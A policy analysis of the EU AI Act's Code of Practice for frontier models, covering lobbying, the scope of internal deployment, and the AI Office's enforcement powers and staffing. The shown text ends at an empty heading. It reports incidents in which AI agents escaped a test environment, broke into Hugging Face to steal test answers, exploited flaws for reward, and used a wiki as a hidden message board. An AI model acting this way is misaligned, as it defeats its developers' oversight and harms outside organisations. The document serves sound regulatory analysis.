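The most disputed change was to the list of risks that every developer of a highly capable model must assess. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, found that Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for assessing the risk of discrimination to become optional. The third draft made it optional. That draft also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

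Human-rights groups objected strongly. The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that a developer could refuse to give European companies building on its models information about any optional risk it had chosen not to assess. Seven MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner in charge, cited case law under which only the legislature can set a law's essential rules. If the choice of mandatory risks is one of those essential rules, the drafters of a voluntary code had no authority to narrow it.

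The final *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to assess four named risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over what they find. The Code is therefore firmest on the risks safety advocates care about most. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on AI welcomed the Code as a "compromise" and a first level of protection.

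Companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else. They attended workshops reserved for model developers. Other participants submitted questions in advance, could not unmute themselves in meetings and got their own workshop only after the third draft. The European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) to share minutes of the company workshops with everyone, but participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received them. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Google, meanwhile, told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers, and a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, objected that "members of civil society" led the working groups.

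The pressure increased towards the end. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading American companies had seen the latest text when other participants had not. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati is at The Future Society, a non-profit that works on the governance of advanced AI. They argued that some officials had come to judge the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so each company could demand changes by threatening not to sign.

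The safety chapter fared better than the copyright chapter, and the chairs only partly explain why. The Act itself required developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) said that the Code should incorporate state-of-the-art practices, so other competent drafters would also have borrowed from what leading developers were already doing. Companies also fought harder over other matters. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but called this "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

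Even so, this is the strongest example of advocates' influence. In 2022 and 2023 they had to persuade politicians who were also hearing from governments, companies and the press. In 2024 and 2025 experts who shared many of their concerns chose the wording of the safety chapter, and a different group could have written a vaguer one from the same Act. These experts got the role by having the right expertise when the AI Office asked for applicants, so their success is weak evidence that more lobbying would have achieved the same.

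### The dispute over effective altruism

The presence of these specialists has become controversial. The 2022 Politico article described the Future of Life Institute as linked to a controversial ideology popular among technology billionaires, and reported worries that it distracted attention from more pressing problems. In March 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the focus on catastrophe in the AI Office's safety unit had growing influence and could affect how the Commission regulates AI companies. In the United States, the Trump administration similarly accuses effective altruists of promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) describes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

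Some of the overlap results from deliberate effort. After the 2023 deal, people in the movement urged others to apply to the AI Office because they expected it to struggle to find staff with technical knowledge, which it did. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed the difficulties to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent the member states. The safety unit had no head at the time. CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* urged the Office to hire people with experience of frontier AI. Such people are scarce, and many of those willing to work for a public salary probably came to the subject through concern about catastrophic risk. These conditions would be likely to produce a unit with many links to effective altruism even if nobody in the Commission favoured the movement.

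Human-rights groups still see a problem even if the explanation is innocent. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies how automated systems affect people's rights, argues in a position paper that nobody should treat artificial general intelligence as inevitable. It associates effective altruism with a "narrow view of human reason" drawn from decision theory and economics, and objects to approaches that avoid democratic questions and trade-offs beyond technology. The third draft of the Code gives this criticism some support. When the drafters decided which risks developers could treat as optional, they moved discrimination down the list and left loss of control where it was. But Google and Microsoft had asked for that change, and the published record does not show that any chair wanted it on principle.

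Safety advocates have argued that the two agendas are compatible. Brakel and Uuk said in 2022 that work on present and future harms "can go hand in hand", since a flaw in a general-purpose model can spread bias to every product built on it. In 2025 Uuk criticised the Commission for a supposedly business-friendly approach that in practice favoured the largest technology companies. The human-rights groups made a similar criticism.

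Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that an MEP asked Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, about the Office's technical capacity. Virkkunen replied that more than 40 of its roughly 140 employees worked in the safety unit and that most of these had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The MEP had not asked about effective altruism, and the reply is compatible with Bertuzzi's report because a cybersecurity expert can also be an effective altruist.

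CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) observed that by September 2026 the wider argument over which risks to put first was becoming divisive. The officials' affiliations cannot settle whether effective altruism has too much influence, but the AI Office's choice of cases could provide better evidence. If it repeatedly investigated loss of control and ignored well-documented discrimination by the same models, the critics would have a strong case. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 do not yet show such a pattern, because they concerned safety incidents that had already happened, which even a regulator with no interest in long-term risks would have reason to ask about.

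## How well product-safety law fits catastrophic risk

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice is the advocates' clearest success in Brussels, but it belongs to a law that the EU modelled on its rules for goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Those rules mostly concern what a company sells. A kettle in a warehouse cannot burn anyone, so an inspector can wait until it reaches the shops with little risk. A frontier developer can cause harm with a model that it never intends to sell. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release.

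### How EU product-safety law works

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power. It has no general power to protect fundamental rights, and national security remains a matter for the member states. It does have broad power to set common rules for the single market, and the AI Act relies mainly on that power. This made product-safety law an obvious model for the Act. The Commission had used it for decades, and companies and national authorities already knew how it worked.

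The process starts with a defined product and an intended purpose, which the manufacturer describes in its instructions and sales material. The law sets general safety requirements, and standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. The law presumes that a product complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request. Before selling the product, the manufacturer checks it against the requirements, usually on its own and sometimes with an independent body. If a fault appears later, the manufacturer must correct the product, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and the authorities can step in if it does not.

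The AI Act follows this process closely for high-risk AI systems. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants knows what the program is for, so it can test how often the program makes mistakes and whether it treats men and women differently. If the program turns out to be biased after release, the provider can withdraw it. Some applicants will have unfairly missed out on a job, but the withdrawal protects everyone who applies later.

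### Where frontier models differ

A frontier model has no single purpose, so its developer cannot test it in the same way. A test of how well it writes marketing copy does not measure whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

The danger can also begin before a model is sold. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before the public could, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Developers increasingly use their best unreleased models to write code and help train the next ones. A model used this way could weaken its developer's security, or pass hidden flaws on to its successor, before any customer had used it.

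Tests before release can also miss much of what a model can do, because people often discover its abilities only after combining it with new tools. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, gives "scaffolding" as one reason why a less advanced model might still pose systemic risk. Scaffolding is software that helps a model carry out longer or more complex tasks. With better scaffolding, a model that passed its tests in January may be able to do much more by June, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

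Recalls also have limits. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded. The European Commission accepts that users can remove safeguards more easily from open models. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less, so whoever does it will usually have no duties under this chapter. Even a complete recall could not end an epidemic that a model had already helped to start.

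### What the general-purpose rules add

The duties on the most capable models start earlier than ordinary product-safety duties, because Article 55 also covers risks from development. According to Commission guidelines quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, a model's life cycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training. The life cycle includes anything the same developer does to the model afterwards.

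The duty to notify the Commission about models above the compute threshold also applies early. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission should hear about a model before its training ends. The Commission expects to start discussing the risks with the developer early in development.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a schedule for these duties. Signatories run quick tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access to the model. They carry out a full risk assessment at least once before release. They must also settle their safety framework, the document that explains how they manage these risks, at least two weeks before release. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of settling it. They review the framework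 every year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests the risks have become unacceptable.

The most direct response to catastrophic risk is the Code's list of four named risks. In ordinary product-safety law, the dangers a manufacturer has to consider depend largely on the purpose it intends for the product. But a signatory to the Code must assess the four named risks for every model with systemic risk, whatever the model is for. CSET notes that the signatory must then keep reducing and reassessing all the risks it has identified until each is acceptable.

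An assessment before sale comes early enough for some of these risks but not others. The last column of this table gives a rough judgement for each.

| Named risk | How the harm could happen | Is a check before sale early enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model helps someone make or use such a weapon | Usually, because the attacker needs access to the model, but not if someone steals it first |
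| Harmful manipulation | A model changes the beliefs or behaviour of many people | Usually, because this normally requires a wide release |
| Cyber offence | A model helps an attacker, or breaks into systems itself | Only partly, because a model can attack from inside its developer's network |
| Loss of control | A model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it | Often not, because this could happen during training, testing or internal use |

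The Code partly addresses the last two rows. According to Pistillo, it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. A signatory's Model Report to the AI Office must explain how the company has used the model to build, oversee or test other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office will therefore learn about internal use, but possibly months after it began, because the report is due only before release.

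### Which models the rules leave out

The compute threshold's main advantage is that a developer can estimate before a training run how much computing power it will need, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the total counted toward the threshold includes computing power used to generate artificial training data, but not failed experiments. A developer that disputes its model's classification must comply with the duties while the Commission considers the case.

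The threshold's weakness is that it stays fixed as models advance. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. The AI Office would then have to split its attention among many models no longer close to the frontier. The experts suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or announcing that enforcement would concentrate on the most advanced models.

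A threshold can also miss a dangerous model that needed less compute. The Commission can still designate such a model, but first it has to know that the model exists and what it can do. For catastrophic risk, missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than regulating too many models, because it could lead to deaths rather than wasted staff time.

The Act leaves a different kind of gap by exempting systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*. A developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has duties for the public product. A system that only the army uses falls outside the Act, even if a private company runs it.

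The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* reproduces the lawmakers' reasons for excluding military and national-security AI from the AI Act. They include the EU treaties and the role of international law in defence. Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, so the courts may have to decide where the exclusion ends, and could narrow it somewhat. But advocates cannot expect the AI Office to supervise military AI, however well they draft the next version of the Code.

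### Does internal deployment count?

For loss of control, the most important uncertainty is whether the AI Act covers internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company. The Act does not mention internal deployment directly, and Pistillo, who examined the question article by article, describes it as open. California's law on frontier AI expressly covers internal use.

The narrow reading starts with Article 2, which sets out who must follow the Act. For AI systems, the article covers companies that place them on the market or put them into service, including for their own use. For general-purpose models, the same sentence mentions only placing on the market, which suggests that lawmakers left out internal use on purpose. The exception for research and prototyping in the definition of a general-purpose model supports this inference, as does Article 2(8), which excludes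 research and testing before a model is on the market or in service. On this reading, a company could use an unreleased model in every department without having any duties for it.

The broad reading relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The recital, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97*, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Frontier developers usually give a model tools, files and access to code, which turn it into a system. If the developer then uses that system in the EU, the model arguably counts as placed on the market even if no customer has seen it.

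The recital does exempt some models that companies use only internally. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the European Commission agrees that the exemption does not cover them. Pistillo also argues that the narrow reading would have odd results, since the Act could apply to a fairly simple system that a developer uses to manage its staff but not to the far more powerful model it uses for research.

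A developer might still argue that an AI system that does AI research is exempt as scientific research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because recital 25 deals separately with research aimed at products. Pistillo distinguishes the two by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. On that analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train with a flaw in order to study that flaw would be exempt, but a model that makes its developer's chips work more efficiently would not.

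Pistillo acknowledges problems with the comparison. The particle collider at CERN is large but plainly scientific. The GDPR's broad concept of scientific research includes privately funded work and technological development. A company's purely scientific result could also end up in its next product.

A developer could challenge the broad reading by arguing that recital 97, like any recital, can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo uses the same principle to reject a wider research exemption that another recital seems to offer. If an American company's staff in Dublin use the model, the Act might apply, so the company could restrict the model to staff in California. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if the company sends the model's output to European staff, but the company could stop doing that too. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only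 the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The broad reading is persuasive for a model that European staff use every day, but much less so for a research model that never leaves the United States. People concerned about loss of control worry more about the second case. Until a court or a new law settles this, advocates should assume that the Act does not cover such models. In the expected-value model, that assumption lowers C, the share of catastrophic risk that an EU duty covers, and stricter enforcement would not raise it.

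### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Code lets the developer decide first whether a model's risks are acceptable. In its safety framework, a signatory divides each risk into levels, describes the safeguards each level requires and estimates when its models will reach the next level. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria, which it must justify to the AI Office.

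Self-assessment is normal in product-safety law, but a toy manufacturer usually has a detailed standard to follow. Until one exists for frontier models, each developer decides both how to test its models and whether they pass. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods, which prevents a company from falling far behind its competitors but helps less if the whole industry's methods are poor.

Product-safety law generally measures risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. Engineers can do this for kettles because they have records of past fires. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the result depends almost entirely on a guess about the probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to a million. No existing test can show which probability is closer to the truth, and a company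 that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the lower one.

Legal scholars have criticised the Act's approach for similar reasons, although they are mainly concerned with fundamental rights. They argue that some harms to rights cannot be calculated from probability and severity, and that many small harms can add up to a serious one. They also object that vague rules leave companies to decide what the law requires, while private standards bodies settle much of the detail with little public involvement. They conclude that a successful Brussels effect could do damage, because other countries would copy the Act's defects and the EU would find it harder to correct them by treaty.

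This criticism predates the Act's final adoption and mostly concerns high-risk systems, but its conclusion also holds for frontier models. If other governments copied a law that applies mainly when a company sells something, they might leave internal deployment unregulated too.

Fines cannot fully make up for lenient self-assessment. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. If the developer has a 20% chance of being caught when it skips an important test, the expected fine is at most €300 million. If an earlier release would bring in more than that, the fine alone gives the company no financial reason to wait.

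The problem is greater for a catastrophe, which could cost far more than the company is worth. A fine afterwards would not compensate the victims or bring back the dead. Fines are more useful before a catastrophe, as a penalty for skipping a test or concealing an incident. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or recall a model. But Article 55 does not make a company wait for approval before releasing a model, so the AI Office has to spot the danger before it causes harm.

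### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it.

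On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking abilities with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a public product. The other was a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI later said it had never intended to release.

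Nobody had bought the prototype or set out to misuse it. The harm came from a safety test, and Article 55 requires developers to test their models adversarially. By contrast, a car maker's crash test does not normally put people outside the laboratory at risk, so a check before sale is a sensible safeguard for cars. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI called the incident a warning about two of the four named risks, evidently loss of control and cyber offence.

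OpenAI's duties for Sol were fairly clear if it had placed the model on the EU market. Sol came out after August 2025, so it did not get the extra time that the Act gives older models. OpenAI had to assess and reduce the risks from the model's use, and secure both the model and its infrastructure. The Commission says the security duty is meant to prevent "theft, misuse or widespread consequences of malfunction", which fits this case well. OpenAI also had to report serious incidents. The Code, which it had signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP.

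The Act may not cover the prototype even under the broad reading of internal deployment, because it exempts testing before a model enters service, and OpenAI was testing the prototype. The Commission might be able to argue that the Act applies if the prototype and Sol came from the same pre-training run, since the Commission treats different stages of development as one model. Otherwise, OpenAI's duties may have covered only Sol, the less capable model.

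The public learned of the incident first from the victim and then from OpenAI. Brando Benifei, an MEP, complained about having to learn of it from OpenAI's blog, which suggests that the EU had no better source. But he does not speak for the AI Office, and because incident reports are confidential, OpenAI could have sent it one without Parliament's knowledge. The AI Office could not yet compel OpenAI to answer questions, and the Commission sent its formal questions later.

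Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found its training might have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their tools failed. One of them used a security flaw to copy a program it was supposed to recreate, and received a reward for completing the task.

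The AI Office might not have learned of these signs through the Code. Signatories must consider near misses in their own assessments, but the reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents. Under the Code, companies should also keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the information might otherwise be lost. The AI Office can use its new powers to request these records, which would help it investigate an incident but not necessarily prevent one.

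### Stronger enforcement or earlier control

Many safety advocates responded to the incident by calling for active enforcement of the existing law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that companies should prevent harm as well as correct it afterwards. The Next Web reports that think tanks, MEPs and dozens of AI experts urged the AI Office in July to use its powers as soon as concerns arose. The argument for enforcement is that the duty to reduce systemic risk is already broad. If the AI Office had held its full powers in early July, it could have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests and ordered improvements.

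The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter take a similar view. They called it the best framework of its kind in the world, though they were judging their own work. But they said that the law still had gaps, including weak protection for whistleblowers, and that the Commission needed far more staff and a team to follow developments in frontier AI. Whistleblowers matter especially for internal deployment, because outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem with a model that only employees can use.

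Other advocates want governments to control development more directly. Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before starting a large training run or giving a powerful model access to the company's own systems. In the EU, developers already notify the Commission, and licensing would require them to request its approval instead. A regulator could then require secure test facilities before a model exists and refuse permission if the company had no convincing plan.

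Licensing would not guarantee a better result. The OpenAI models escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, and an inspector might have missed it. Officials would also have to judge a model's risks before anyone could test it, which requires more expertise than checking a company's paperwork. Excessive caution could delay useful research, while a licence granted too easily could give people false confidence.

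The EU can bar an American company from selling a model in Europe if the company trained it unsafely, but that threat means little if the company never planned to sell the model. The United States could order the same company to stop a training run in the country. People who think catastrophe is most likely to come from the misuse of widely available models can therefore regard the AI Act as broadly adequate if the AI Office enforces it, but those who mainly fear losing control of a model inside an American company have much less reason to rely on it.

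## How the AI Office enforces the rules on frontier developers

A frontier developer does not need approval to release a model in the EU, so the duty to reduce systemic risk depends on what the AI Office does when it suspects a company is not meeting it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers ranging from sending written questions to removing a model from the market. By early December it had not publicly gone beyond written questions.

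### From a question to a fine

The table lists the steps from mildest to most severe, but the Commission does not always have to follow this order. For example, it can fine a company for ignoring a question even if it has not tested the company's model.

| Step | What triggers it | What the developer can contest | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | The Commission wants to check compliance | Whether the information is necessary; the deadline | The Commission sets a deadline and can extend it |
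| Model evaluation | Earlier answers are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | The reasons for requesting access; the independence of outside experts | The Commission sets a deadline for access, but the evaluation has no time limit |
| Corrective measures | A breach of the basic duties, or serious concern after an evaluation | The evidence; the developer can also offer commitments | Normally at least 10 working days to respond |
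| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" | Whether a milder measure would be enough | Normally at least 10 working days to respond, but less in an emergency |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach, or failure to cooperate with an earlier step | The preliminary findings, then the fine itself in court | At least 21 days to respond; the Commission normally has five years to impose the fine |

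Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can request information from a developer without suspecting a breach. It can ask for the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. A developer can object that a question is unrelated to its legal duties, which is a serious argument when the question concerns a model it never released. But a company that refuses to answer, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine even if its model is safe.

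The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The article mentions access through APIs (connections that let software query a model) and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules, also lists the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that runs it. Officials can ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off its logging so that it cannot see which tests they run and prepare its next model for them.

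The Commission can enforce documentation rules more easily than it can make a developer fix a dangerous model. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and EU representatives, but that clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risk. To request mitigation, the Commission must first carry out an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It could still try to fine the developer for breaching Article 55, but a fine would not directly make the model safer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

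Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before the Commission restricts a model, withdraws it from sale or recalls it, but a court would probably still want strong evidence that a milder measure would not work. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Under that regulation, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the authorities act, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

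In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A developer might challenge an order like this because the Act's own articles on these powers do not mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model, and that the new rules merely let it act faster.

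### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion.

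The same formula caps a fast-growing company's fine at a smaller share of its current revenue. If a developer's revenue triples in a year, 3% of the previous year's revenue is only 1% of the current year's. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the company promised under the Code of Practice, so the actual fine could be far below the maximum.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer, which can inspect the evidence and reply in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A slow investigation is therefore unlikely to run out of time, but it could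 end long after the developer has replaced the model.

OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the Hugging Face incident itself was retroactive, because the incident happened in July 2026, before the Commission could impose fines. That argument would be much weaker if OpenAI failed to answer questions or left a security weakness in place after 2 August.

### What the Commission has done so far

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to a new model. Anthropic was more difficult, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with MEPs and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos by June. At the end of July, however, The Next Web reported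 that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled in recent months to get access to some frontier models.

Both companies told the Commission about their security incidents before the public knew. An EU official said on 31 July, in a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, that the companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally". Brando Benifei's complaint about learning of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog therefore seems to apply to Parliament, not the Commission.

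The first formal requests followed on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but indicated that the AI Office expected companies to have worked out whether the rules covered them, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

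Commissioner Virkkunen would not name the recipients of the August requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports her saying that the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Most requests went to companies that had not yet been talking informally to the AI Office, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The requests therefore seem to have been partly a way to find out whether less familiar companies were complying. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

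In September OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If the incident was serious enough for the reporting duty to apply, OpenAI had to report it "without undue delay", but outsiders cannot check whether it did so without knowing the filing date.

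Regnier also made the Commission's strongest public threat so far. Cornelißen quotes him as saying on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. By then, after months of difficulty over access, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But ENISA is a separate agency, and the Commission did not describe these tests as a formal evaluation under Article 92.

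On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by their systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

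The dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models then became a practical problem. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the law applies to models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers disagree about the law's scope. A developer that refused to answer for this reason could take the issue to the Court of Justice by challenging the resulting fine. But it would have to explain publicly why regulators should not ask about an attack by its model.

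In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. That question may prove the most important, because if developers find it harder to tell what their models are doing, the AI Office has less reason to trust the risk assessments they send it.

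Three months after the first formal requests, the Commission was still asking questions. It had good reason to establish the facts first, because a badly prepared case could fail in court. But AI companies move faster, and by 10 September ENISA was already testing GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than Sol. In November three non-profits, joined by two MEPs and several researchers, urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

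### Staff and technical capacity

The 36-person evaluation unit reported in July and the safety unit of more than 40 that Virkkunen described in June may be the same group counted differently. In May, five MEPs from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's staffing did not match its tasks. One of them, Axel Voss, had earlier called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

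If the Code's safety chapter applies to 10 companies, which is within the range its drafters expected, 36 people would have to cover four named risks at each company, or less than one person per risk per company. They must also read incident reports, answer developers' questions and prepare legal cases.

The office's pay makes it hard to hire more specialists. Transformer found job postings in 2025 with lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff also have to be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers, including British researchers who aren't also EU citizens. The office has still attracted some strong candidates, including a researcher from Oxford and a former member of the UK's AI Security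 Institute.

The AI Office took a long time to fill its senior scientific and safety posts. Matthieu Delescluse became head of AI safety in December 2025, about a year and a half after the office was set up (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but Euronews (2025) found the post still empty the following May. The adviser's job includes a particular focus on testing and evaluating models, so the delay left a gap while the office was preparing for enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only after enforcement had begun.

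Outside experts can supply some of the missing capacity. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint panel members directly, choose other specialists through an open call or hire a contractor. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with a developer in the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but the companies with the most experience of testing frontier models may have gained it by working for the developers. AI Office staff would still have to choose the tests, interpret the results and defend them in court.

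Britain took a different approach with its AI Security Institute. The table uses figures from 2025 and 2026, so the comparison is rough.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, including more than 40 in the safety unit (June 2026) | About 250, including about 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at launch |
| Recruitment | EU citizens only | Nearly all nationalities for many technical posts |
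| Law on frontier models to enforce | Yes | No (autumn 2025) |

The British institute can also pay more than ordinary civil service posts do, and its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. Britain has more people able to test the models, but the institute had no law like the EU's to enforce. The AI Office can demand access and punish developers that refuse.

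The staff shortage affects some enforcement steps more than others. A few lawyers can send 30 companies a questionnaire. Proving that a company missed a deadline takes little technical skill, but testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid takes much more. The Commission cannot request mitigation under Article 93 without an evaluation, so the shortage most affects enforcement of the duty to mitigate risks, which safety advocates value above the others.

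### Whether the threat of exclusion works

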